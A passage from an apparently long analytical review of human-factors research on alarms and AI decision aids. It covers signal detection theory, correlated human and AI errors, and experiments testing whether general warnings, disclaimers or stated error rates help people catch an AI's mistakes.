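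Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, did a similar calculation for advice of any kind. In their example, an aid is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. Considering the advice takes time, so the user is right in only 40% of the cases where they reject it. If the user accepts half of the advice at random, the two together are right 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone. If the user instead accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, accuracy rises to 66%, still below the 70% they would get by always accepting. With an aid that is right just 55% of the time, a user who accepts 90% of the good advice and 10% of the bad reaches 68%, which is better than the aid or the user alone.

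The number of checks a person must make depends partly on where the designer set the alarm's threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated monitor and the operator it alerts as a single detection system. They found that the best threshold for the alarm alone is not the best for the two together, and that designers should take the operator's workload into account. With the more lenient version of the example alarm, which gives 99 hits and 350 false alarms, a person with time to check all 449 alarms would report 89 real events and 35 harmless cases, for a recall of 89% and a precision of 72%. They would report eight more real events than with the original threshold but make two and a half times as many checks, and an operator too busy to make them might ignore more alarms.

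### More cautious, or better at telling cases apart?

Two people in the table act on exactly half of the 180 alarms. One ignores 90 at random and catches 45 events, while the other checks them all, rejects 90 and catches 81. An experimenter who recorded only how often people complied could not tell the two apart.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide the shortfall from the best achievable result into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other, *discrimination loss*, comes from following it in the wrong cases. They suggest that figures on the AI's accuracy could correct mistaken beliefs about how often it is right. If people have the right beliefs but still choose badly between the AI's judgement and their own, better incentives or a better display of the evidence may help.

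Signal detection theory has a similar distinction, between criterion and sensitivity. A warning may make people more cautious about reporting an event, which shifts their criterion. It may also lead them to look at evidence they would otherwise have skipped, which can raise the combined sensitivity of the person and the alarm. Ignoring alarms at random is worse than using a stricter criterion. If the designer tightened the example alarm's threshold to cut false alarms from 90 to 45, it would still catch 82 events. Ignoring half the alarms at random also leaves 45 false alarms, but it catches only 45 events and lowers the combined sensitivity (d′) from 2.56 to 1.52.

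Checking every alarm raises d′ to 3.20, with a criterion of 0.72. Following every alarm and checking every silence gives the same d′ but a criterion of −0.72. In both cases the gain comes from checking, and a notice about errors contributes only by prompting people to check.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to how people detect an AI's errors. Sensitivity is how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error. People who have just heard that a system is unreliable could report more errors without getting better at recognizing them.

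*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports that AI recommendations shifted people's criterion without significantly changing d′ or overall accuracy. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, either alone or with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups that saw the AI's recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than those working alone, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34. The shift was largest in the group that also saw explanations and signs of the AI's uncertainty. The experiment did not test warnings about errors, but a study of disclosure that reported only accuracy could miss the same kind of shift.

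Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, tested 40 students in a flight simulation. The students decided more accurately which alarms to respond to when the alarms signalled how likely a malfunction was, but their response bias did not change. These alarms gave the students a reason to treat one alarm differently from another, which a general warning about errors cannot do.

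Knowing the alarm's overall error rates can still raise the team's sensitivity (d′) if the person looks at every case and needs to know how much weight to give the alarm. A person who gives it too little weight gets the results of their own judgement, and one who gives it too much gets the alarm's results. In the example, the person and the alarm each have 90% recall and 50% precision, and the right weight raises these to 95% and 69%. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that the benefit is greatest when the person and the alarm are about equally good. If both have a d′ of 1, the best combination reaches about 1.3. If the alarm has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, the best combination reaches only 2.06, so a person who gives the alarm slightly too little weight can easily do worse than the alarm alone.

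People tend to give too much weight to useless aids and too little to good ones, as they did in the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) found that people gave a good aid too little weight even when they knew how good it was. In three experiments, students judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. They learned beforehand that the aid was right 93% of the time, and after every trial they learned whether their own answer was right. The aid raised their d′ by about half a point, but using it optimally would have added another 0.65 to 0.75. In the first experiment, they had a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, while copying the aid would have given them 93% and 7%. Everyone knew the 93% figure, so the experiments don't show whether knowing it helped.

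In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people worked with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. They discounted the aid's advice, which was close to the best strategy with the 60% aid but lost them much of the benefit of the better ones. A notice that dwells on a good aid's mistakes could therefore lead people to discount its advice even more.

### When is an alarm worth obeying?

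If nobody can check an alarm, the choice is to act on it or ignore it. Let C be the cost of a needless response and L the loss that a justified response averts. With a precision of p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C, because the response is needless with probability 1 − p. The expected cost of ignoring the alarm is pL. Acting is better when

pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the person should act if

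p > C / (C + L)

If a miss and a needless response are equally bad, the threshold for responding is a 50% chance that the alarm is right. If a miss (L) is twenty times as bad as a needless response (C), the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. At a base rate of 1%, the example alarm is right only 8.3% of the times it sounds, but this is above 4.8%, so responding is still the better choice. In 1,000 cases, the alarm sounds 108 times. Responding every time causes 99C of harm through needless responses and prevents 180C of harm by averting nine misses.

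*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) gives a simpler version of the rule, in which a person should act if the probability of success exceeds the cost. A success is worth one unit, and the person bears the cost c whether or not the action succeeds. A justified action therefore gains 1 − c and a needless one loses c, so the formula gives a threshold of c.

The rule shows how a true statement could do harm. People who hear that eleven in twelve alarms are false may well start to ignore them, although at these values of C and L they should respond to every one. Telling users the alarm's precision gives them p, but they also need some idea of C and L. C should include all the losses from a needless response, such as those from an evacuation or an interrupted operation, while L should include only the damage that a response can prevent.

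The same costs determine how readily a person who can check an alarm should overrule it. With a base rate of 10% and L twenty times C, following all 180 alarms costs 90C in needless responses. If the person instead checks every alarm and accepts 90% of real events and 10% of harmless cases, they make only nine needless responses but miss nine real events. The total cost rises to 189C, even if the checks themselves are free.

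The problem is the person's standard of evidence. Half of these alarms are real, and losing an event does twenty times as much harm as a needless response, so the person should overrule an alarm only if what they see is at least twenty times as likely to come from a harmless case as from an event. Someone with the same eyesight who applied this standard would dismiss 49 of the 90 false alarms and on average lose fewer than one of the 90 real events. The total harm would fall to about 54C. This is a reduction of 36C over 180 checks, so checking is worthwhile if each check adds less than 0.2C, a fifth of the harm of a needless response.

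### When the person and the alarm make the same mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that the person's errors are independent of the alarm's. In practice, the person and the alarm often rely on the same image or sensor readings, so the same input may cause both to make mistakes. Sorkin and Woods allowed for this by modeling the operator and the automated monitor as observing noisy channels that are partially correlated.

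Suppose the person still accepts 90% of all events and 10% of all harmless cases, but half of their errors fall on cases that the alarm also gets wrong. They then accept 45 of the 90 false alarms and find only five of the ten events that the alarm missed. This amounts to a correlation of 0.44 between their errors and the alarm's. If they err on exactly the same cases as the alarm, checking achieves nothing:

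| The person's errors | Recall after checking every alarm | Precision after checking every alarm | Missed events found by checking silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the alarm's | 81% | 90% | 9 of 10 |
| Half shared with the alarm | 85% | 65% | 5 of 10 |
| All shared with the alarm | 90% | 50% | 0 of 10 |

When the person's errors overlap more with the AI's, the person overrules fewer correct alarms, so recall after checking alarms rises, but most of the gain in precision disappears. The number of checks is the same in every row.

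Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, had people and an automated alarm monitor information that was independent, partly independent or fully dependent. The more the person's information and the alarm's depended on each other, the lower their combined sensitivity. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the information overlapped most, a condition that is probably closer to real work.

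Lehner and colleagues thought the effect was usually small, but their numerical example understates it. They assume that the user solves only problems that the aid solves too, but they also raise the user's accuracy after rejecting advice from 40% to 60%. If that accuracy stays at 40%, the overlap lowers the moderately discriminating user's overall accuracy from 66% to 61%.

Recent measurements suggest that people's errors often overlap substantially with those of AI models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people with AI models on 3,957 questions about overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. Groups of three people, using their most common answer, were right on about 76% of the questions that one of the models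 got right but only 37% of those it got wrong. Even so, always picking the right answer when either the group or the model had it would have raised accuracy from the model's 65% to 78%.

Seeing the AI's output may make people more likely to be wrong where the AI is wrong. When people in that study saw the model's candidate answers with reasons for each, they were right on only 21% of the questions it got wrong, down from 37%. They did better on the questions it got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed (from 62.5% to 61.7%). Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. Müller and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated chocolate factory, where the system sometimes highlighted the supposed fault. When the highlight was in the wrong place, people spent less time searching the rest of the image and looked at the real fault less often.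 Showing the evidence for an alarm may make checking quicker, but it also makes the check less independent.

Byun and Wilder's model gives a reason to tell people how accurate an AI is when its errors overlap with their own. In the model, a rational person who knows the AI's accuracy can benefit whenever its prediction adds anything to what they already know. A person who knows only its minimum accuracy can be sure of benefiting if its errors are negatively correlated with their own. If the errors are positively correlated, they can be sure only when the correlation is small compared with that minimum accuracy and the noise in their own judgement. Byun and Wilder also found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated in forecasting and social science. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlations but did not reliably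 remove them.

The person in their model already knows how closely the AI's predictions track their own, and needs to learn only how accurate the AI is. Users of an alarm may know neither. The example alarm has a precision of 50% in every row of the table above, so telling users that figure would not show them how much they could gain by checking. *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a study of reliance on language models, argues that the best interventions help people verify an output and need not make the whole system transparent. For an alarm, that could mean showing a reading from a different sensor, whose errors have other causes.

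## Does a general warning that the system makes mistakes help?

A general warning gives users no way to tell a false alarm from a real one, so it can improve decisions only by making people look harder at the evidence or weigh it differently. Researchers at the University of Warwick tested this in three experiments, published in 2023, on software that marks suspicious areas in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). They taught participants with no medical training to recognise a few examples of tumours and pasted the same examples into normal mammograms. On some images, a red box marked an area that the software had supposedly flagged.

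In the first experiment, half of the 400 images contained a cancer or a benign lump. Before starting, 20 people read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and another 20 read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The wording made no significant difference to misses (p = 0.32) or false alarms (p = 0.71). This is only weak evidence that mild warnings do nothing, because an experiment with 20 people in each group has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger.

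The second experiment used much stronger wording and 40 new participants. Half of the 200 images contained a cancer. The software correctly marked 60 of those 100 cancers, put its box in the wrong place on 20 and showed no box on the other 20. It also put a box on 25 of the 100 clear images, so 60 of its 105 boxes (57%) marked a real cancer. One group read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored. The other read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and should be used.

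People told to ignore the boxes missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place (a difference of 0.69 standard deviations) and gave fewer false alarms when a box appeared on a clear image (0.72 standard deviations). When the box was right, they missed no more cancers than the other group. These results are promising but not strong. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were only about twice as likely if the two differences were real as if they were not. The improvement also affected only 20 of the cancers and 25 of the clear images. Averaged over all kinds of image, neither misses (p = 0.19) nor false alarms (p = 0.12) fell significantly, although sensitivity (d′) did improve (p = 0.04).

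A bigger problem is that no group received neutral instructions, so praise for the software may have made one group worse, instead of the warning making the other better. Telling people to ignore a tool also goes further than warning them about it, and a hospital that had bought the software would be unlikely to do so. People given this instruction still made more errors when the box was wrong. In the third experiment, which used the same messages but had cancers in only 10% of images, the warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers.

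### Three experiments with a biased AI

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) compared people who read a warning with people who did not. Participants played doctors diagnosing a fictitious disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined the diagnosis. Dark cells made up 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the cells in an image.

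A simulated AI labelled each of the first 60 samples as positive or negative. It mislabelled all ten samples of one kind, those with 40% dark cells in the first experiment and 60% in the other two, and labelled the other 50 correctly. The participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

Half of the samples were positive, so this was a classification task rather than a watch for rare events. Participants could see the evidence beside the AI's label without extra effort and had no second task. If a warning can get people to check, it should do so under these conditions.

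The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" (64 people) | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" (52) | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure (59) | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning (100) | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning (98) | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning (81) | 32% | 15% |
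| 3 | No warning (84) | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI (78) | 4% | 6% |

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"?

Experiment 1 tested whether the wording of an error rate matters. It divided 175 students into three groups. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and the third only that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors. (Vicente and Matute rounded the true error rate, which was 16.7%.) The group told that 20% were wrong made the fewest errors, and Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising an AI's errors over its accuracy.

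Their data don't show that this wording works better. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group without a figure, but only in the second half of the phase with the AI. The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from the group without a figure, but that doesn't mean the "20% wrong" wording works better than the "80% correct" one. A direct comparison of the two found no reliable difference (p = 0.997 in the second half).

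Earlier studies that Vicente and Matute cite had mixed results on this. Lacson and colleagues found that describing a diagnostic aid as 80% correct or 20% incorrect influenced how people used it. Kim and Song found that people who read either figure trusted an AI less and were less likely to accept its suggestions than people who read no figure, but which figure they read made no difference.

After the task, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The average estimate was 27% in the "20% wrong" group, 35% in the "80% correct" group and 22% in the group without a figure. This last group, which had read nothing about errors, gave the most accurate estimate on average but copied the most errors. If the figures helped, they may have done so by making people more careful, not by correcting their beliefs about how often the AI was wrong.

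### A warning without figures

In Experiment 2, 198 people recruited online read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. About half also read that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". People who read this warning copied the AI's errors 17% of the time, compared with 30% for those who didn't, and the difference between the groups over the whole experiment was significant (p = 0.005).

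For some participants the AI's errors were all false positives, and for others they were all misses. This makes it possible to calculate recall and precision from the error rates that Vicente and Matute report for each kind of sample:

| | AI alone | Person with AI, no warning | Person with AI, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives false positives: recall | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| AI gives false positives: precision | 75% | 89% | 95% |
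| AI misses cases: recall | 67% | 92% | 93% |
| AI misses cases: precision | 100% | 99% | 99% |

When the AI gave false positives, precision was about six points higher with the warning, and recall was no lower. When the AI missed cases, recall was only about one point higher with the warning. This difference may be due to chance, since the warning's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of error (p = 0.11). In both cases, most of the improvement over the AI came from people noticing its errors themselves, which they did well even without a warning.

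Experiment 3 repeated the comparison with 243 people and gave a less encouraging result. People with the warning copied 32% of the AI's errors, compared with 35% for people without it, and the difference was not significant. A third group, which read the warning but never had the AI, misclassified the same samples only 4% of the time.

Vicente and Matute still regard this as a replication of the warning's benefit. After they switched the AI off, the people without a warning made significantly more errors than those who had never had the AI, while the people with a warning did not. But the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other (15% and 24%), so the inference is faulty for the same reason as in Experiment 1.

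The second and third experiments used the same warning and nearly the same procedure, so it is reasonable to combine their results. Weighting each result by its statistical precision gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points in copied errors, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 16. The warning therefore probably reduces copying of the AI's errors. Since the AI made ten errors in 60 samples, a 9-point reduction means about one fewer copied error per person.

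Taking the AI away reduced errors far more than the warning did. Over all 60 samples in Experiment 3, both groups with the AI were wrong about 6% of the time, compared with about 3% for the group without it. The AI seemed to help on the samples with 40% dark cells, which it labelled correctly. People without it got 13% of those wrong, compared with 3% to 5% for people with it. But it caused more errors on the samples it mislabelled than it prevented on these. A warning is a poor remedy when an AI is less accurate than its users, though Vicente and Matute point out that employers might still want such a system because it saves time.

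### Telling people to stay sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested telling people to question an AI every time, rather than only reminding them that it can be wrong. The four experiments had 131 participants. Some judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. Others sorted abstract shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. Everyone first judged 216 images alone and then, in a later session, judged them with labels from a simulated AI. About 90% of the labels were right at the start and end of that session, but in the middle their accuracy fell in steps to 45%.

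All participants learned that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors, so even the control group received a general warning, along with advice to use the AI. The other group also read that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones. They were told to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The sceptical instructions didn't help. The AI raised d′ by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the control group. The counts of accepted and rejected labels show how little changed:

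| | Sceptical instructions | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's label when it was wrong | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Rejected the AI's label when it was right | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Correct decisions overall | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Correct decisions if they had accepted every label | 79.7% | 79.7% |

The sceptical group rejected slightly more wrong labels, but also slightly more correct ones, and correct labels were about four times as common as wrong ones. In the analysis of d′, the sceptical group gained reliably less from correct labels, while its advantage on wrong labels could have been due to chance. Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes, suggested a benefit.

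Scepticism can't help much if people can't recognise the errors. Working alone, these participants had an average d′ of 0.95, which corresponds to being right about 68% of the time, while the AI was right about 80% of the time. When they disagreed with it, the AI was usually right. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, by contrast, people working alone were right 97% of the time, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement.

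### Disclaimers on chatbots

Chatbots often show a warning that their answers may be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested such a disclaimer with 400 crowdworkers, who answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from a language model. For about a quarter of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.

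On the logic questions, where the advice was wrong half the time, people with the disclaimer switched to 44% of the wrong suggestions that differed from their own answer, compared with 56% in the control group. They also switched to slightly more of the correct suggestions (71% versus 66%). Neither change was clearly significant on its own, but the ratio of good to bad switches improved from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). On the jars, people with the disclaimer moved their answers less towards the advice but did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

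The result for the logic questions is fragile. Each group answered only about 200 of them, and the result is one of 36 comparisons between an intervention and the control group. About two of those would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* therefore offers some evidence that a disclaimer changes which advice people follow, but the disclaimer did not significantly change how many questions they got right.

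Results from other chatbot studies are no clearer. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's output. They also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced students' reliance on wrong answers. Perhaps a warning needs to be visible when people decide whether to rely on an answer, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

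In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on how people deal with false answers from AI advisers. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to reach diagnoses, and the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much of its advice they took.

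More specific warnings may work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people learned where an AI tended to fail. In three tasks, this helped them notice its errors and rely on it more appropriately.

Vicente and Matute's task shows why this could make such a difference. Their general warning applied equally to all 60 samples. A notice that the AI made mistakes when the two colours were nearly balanced would have applied to only 20, including all ten that the AI got wrong. People could then have checked those 20 carefully and accepted the AI's labels for the other 40. But writing such a notice requires knowing where the system fails, and a developer who knows that may prefer to fix the problem.

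### Trust, checking and correct decisions

A warning could change how much people say they trust a system, how much they check its output, and how often they make the right decision, but it may change one of these without changing the others. Someone may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. Blanchard and colleagues similarly distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance. They found that nearly all studies measured reliance, but few measured the scepticism or verification that was supposed to produce it.

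Warnings had little effect on stated trust in most of these experiments. After Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had used the AI rated their trust in medical AI at 6.24 out of 9 if they had read the warning and 6.31 if they had not. Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instructions also had no clear effect on trust. Their participants' trust fell when the AI's labels got worse, and it stayed low after the labels improved. But participants performed as well with the AI at the end as at the start, which suggests they were using it much as before.

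*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) studied trust in more detail, with 418 people chosen to represent the UK population. Participants saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They rated how far they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. One of the five groups had first seen that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion.

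This disclosure had a small effect on the ratings of individual cases, compared with a group that had seen no examples. It had no significant effect on overall trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences between people, such as their general tendency to trust AI. The group that saw the disclosure also did not differ significantly from a group that had seen the same examples of confident and unconfident predictions without it, so it is unclear whether learning about the AI's weakness made any difference.

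Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand. On a measure of how far each trust rating was from the AI's actual performance, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation and the introductory information about 3%. Part of that difference comes from the measure itself. The AI performed better on some sets than on others, so even people who gave every case the same rating would have been closer to the AI's actual performance on some sets. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the information 5.4%. Participants also made no diagnoses, so the study can't show whether any of this would have affected their decisions.

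The little evidence on whether warnings make people check more is not encouraging. In the second Warwick experiment, people had ten seconds for each mammogram but took an average of 1.6 seconds when told to ignore the boxes and 1.7 seconds when told to use them. In the chatbot experiment, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't. Time is a crude measure, since someone may look more carefully without looking for longer. Vicente and Matute instead asked people whether they had noticed any errors. In their second experiment, 93% of those who were warned said yes, compared with 82% of those who weren't, but in the third the figures were much closer (85% and 81%).

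Checking was also unusually easy in these tasks because the evidence was already on the screen. An operator who has to leave another task to check an alarm would need a stronger reason than a general reminder. A warning doesn't give operators more time to check, and people in the simulated chemical plant checked less once they had a third task.

### Do people stop noticing the warning?

Most of these participants read the warning once and finished the experiment within an hour. In real use, the same notice may appear beside every output for months. People tend to respond less and less to a repeated signal that has no consequences, which psychologists call *habituation*. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* raises this possibility, which it calls alarm fatigue, and suggests that disclaimers may work best for new users or short interactions. The experiment did not test this, because each person saw only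 four pieces of advice.

There is reason to expect users to habituate to a notice that accompanies every output. The notice appears whether the output is right or wrong, so seeing it doesn't change the odds of an error. Treated as an alarm, it has a precision equal to the system's error rate. If the system is right 90% of the time, nine out of ten notices appear beside a correct output.

People were slow to respond to warnings in Getty and colleagues' study when a quarter of the warnings were real, so they are unlikely to pay more attention to a notice that is justified a tenth of the time. Someone who already knows that the system makes mistakes can reasonably ignore the notice, because they learn nothing new from rereading it.

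Showing the notice less often would make it more informative. With the example alarm at a base rate of 10%, a notice shown only when the alarm sounds would be justified half the time. But users would get no notice for the ten events the alarm misses, and those misses may be the errors that matter most. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* similarly suggests inserting disclaimers only where error rates are particularly high, or working them into the conversation to make them less repetitive.

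People could also forget a single warning. Unlike habituation, this would call for more reminders instead of fewer. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people without a figure copied more of the AI's errors as the task went on, while those who had read a figure stayed about as cautious. In the third, errors rose during the assisted phase even among people who had read the general warning. These tasks took about a quarter of an hour, which is too short to show much about either problem in a job.

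*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports an exploratory survey in which 52 people rated short texts on finance, medicine and AI that had a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all. For the texts about AI, people reported slightly less influence from a disclaimer at the top (3.11 out of 5) than when there was no disclaimer (3.12). Todkar takes this as a sign of habituation, meaning that people had learned to overlook such banners. But people who rated the influence of a disclaimer that wasn't there can't have been answering the question as intended. The survey also did not vary how often people had seen a disclaimer before, so it can't distinguish habituation from a disclaimer that never had any effect.

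### Can a disclaimer make a system seem more trustworthy?

Todkar also suggests that a disclaimer can increase trust, because people take an admission of weakness as a sign of honesty. One participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. The evidence that disclaimers generally increase trust comes from comments like this one, not from higher trust ratings with a disclaimer than without.

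In the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who knew why an aid might err kept more of their trust in it after seeing it make mistakes. Such an explanation can make an error look like an expected limitation, and a general warning might have a similar effect by lowering expectations in advance. Keeping that trust would be useful with a good system, since people would not abandon it after its first error, but harmful with a poor one.

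But the larger experiments don't show such an increase. The warning left trust almost unchanged in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, and people in the chatbot experiment found the advice somewhat less helpful when it came with a disclaimer. A warning can also make people trust a model too little. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

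## Does stating an error rate help, and which rate?

Users given only a general warning must guess how often the system is wrong. A figure is more informative, but every detector has several error rates, and they can differ widely. At a base rate of 10%, the example alarm is right in 90% of cases, but only half of its alarms are correct. Whether a figure helps depends partly on which rate users are given and whether they can apply it to a particular alarm or silence.

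### Three figures for one detector

Du and colleagues compared different figures with 60 university students in their drone task, which combines tracking with looking for threats in photographs. Threats appeared in 15 of every 50 rounds, a base rate of 30%. Each student did 50 rounds with a less reliable detector (d′ of 1.5), which caught 13 of the 15 threats and gave 11 false alarms, and 50 with a more reliable one (d′ of 3), which caught 14 and gave 4.

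One group of students learned the detector's overall success rate, another its two predictive values, and another its hit rate and correct rejection rate. The experimenters explained the figures with a table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, and students had to calculate theirs correctly for a different example before they could start. The figures stayed on the screen, and everyone saw after each round whether their decision had been right. Students could earn up to ten points per round for tracking and five for detection, and they lost half a point for each second they took to report a threat.

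| | Overall success | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less reliable detector: figures shown** | 74% | 54% (alarms), 92% (silences) | 87% and 69% |
| Accepted a silence without checking | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Acted on an alarm without checking | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Tracking score | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| **More reliable detector: figures shown** | 90% | 78% (alarms), 97% (silences) | 93% and 89% |
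| Accepted a silence without checking | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Acted on an alarm without checking | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Tracking score | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.1 |

Students who knew the predictive values relied much more on the detector's silence. With the less reliable detector, they accepted 84% of silences without checking, well above both other groups. With the more reliable detector, their acceptance rate differed significantly only from that of the group given the hit and correct rejection rates. The kind of figure had no significant effect on how often students acted on alarms without checking or on how much they trusted the detector.

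The students may have followed the numbers they were shown. With the less reliable detector, the predictive-values group read that 92% of silences were correct. The overall-success group read that the detector was correct 74% of the time. The remaining group read a correct rejection rate of 69%, which is easy to mistake for the chance that a silence is correct. Reliance on silence followed the same order, highest in the predictive-values group and lowest in the remaining group. The figures for alarms rose in that order (54%, 74% and 87%), and the predictive-values group was the least willing to act on an alarm without checking, though that difference could be due to chance.

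The more reliable detector had an overall success rate of 90% and a correct rejection rate of 89%. Students who were told the overall success rate accepted 80% of its silences, while those told the correct rejection rate accepted 60%, so the size of the number can't be the whole explanation. To use a correct rejection rate properly, students also needed the base rate, which Du and colleagues did not give them.

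### Better tracking, but no better detection

All three groups made the right decision about equally often. The groups given overall success rates or predictive values scored higher on tracking than the group given hit and correct rejection rates. They also had higher combined scores for the two tasks (10.6 and 11.0 points a round, respectively, with the less reliable detector, compared with 9.9). Their combined scores did not differ significantly from each other, even though the predictive-values group relied far more on the detector's silence.

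Detection accuracy was unlikely to change much, because the less reliable detector was silent in 26 rounds and only two of those contained a threat. Students given the hit and correct rejection rates checked about 16 of these rounds, and students given predictive values checked about four. Twelve extra checks would find about one more threat per person, which would raise accuracy by two percentage points, roughly the standard error of each group's average. Du and colleagues reported only the share of correct decisions, which doesn't separate missed threats from false reports, so their results can't show whether recall or precision changed.

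In this game, it was not worth making twelve checks to find one more threat. Finding the threat earned at most five points, while the students who checked more scored about one tracking point less than the predictive-values group in each of the 50 rounds. At an airport, twelve quick checks might be worth making to find one more weapon, and a figure that discouraged them would do harm.

Another reason Du and colleagues give for calling the predictive-values group's reliance more appropriate is that it came closest to the negative predictive value. In their view, someone who knows that 92% of silences are correct should check eight silences in every hundred. This has the same flaw as their airport example. Nobody can tell which eight to check, so if one silence is worth checking, all hundred are.

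Every group in the experiment had a figure, so the results show that some figures are better than others, but not that any figure is better than none. The nearest comparison is Schuler and Yang's experiment, in which students without a figure accepted 65% of silences by the end. But the detector's silences were less reliable in that experiment, so those students had more reason to check.

### Stating the false alarm rate

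Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, compared people who were told how many false alarms to expect with people who were not. The 70 participants looked for mines in sonar images of the seafloor, and half of the images contained one. In two blocks of 100 images, a detector drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Its d′ (2.0) and overall accuracy (83%) were the same in both blocks, but its threshold was lower in one, a setting Knocton and colleagues called "high". Before each block, one randomly chosen group read whether the setting was high or low and how many false alarms to expect.

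Everyone, including the "uninformed" group, heard that the detector was not entirely perfect and that its operators could change its number of false alarms. They also saw an example of a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. The experiment therefore compared a general warning alone with a warning plus a figure. Unlike Du's students, participants got no feedback during these blocks, so they could not easily work out the error rates themselves.

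| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines the detector found (of 50) | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms (on 50 images without a mine) | 6 | 12 |
| Precision | 87% | 79% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 88% |
| "Trials" with a false alarm, according to the script | 12% | 24% |
| Actual share of all trials with a false alarm | 6% | 12% |
| Criterion (c) of people with the figure | 1.12 | 1.09 |
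| Criterion (c) of people without it | 1.12 | 1.01 |

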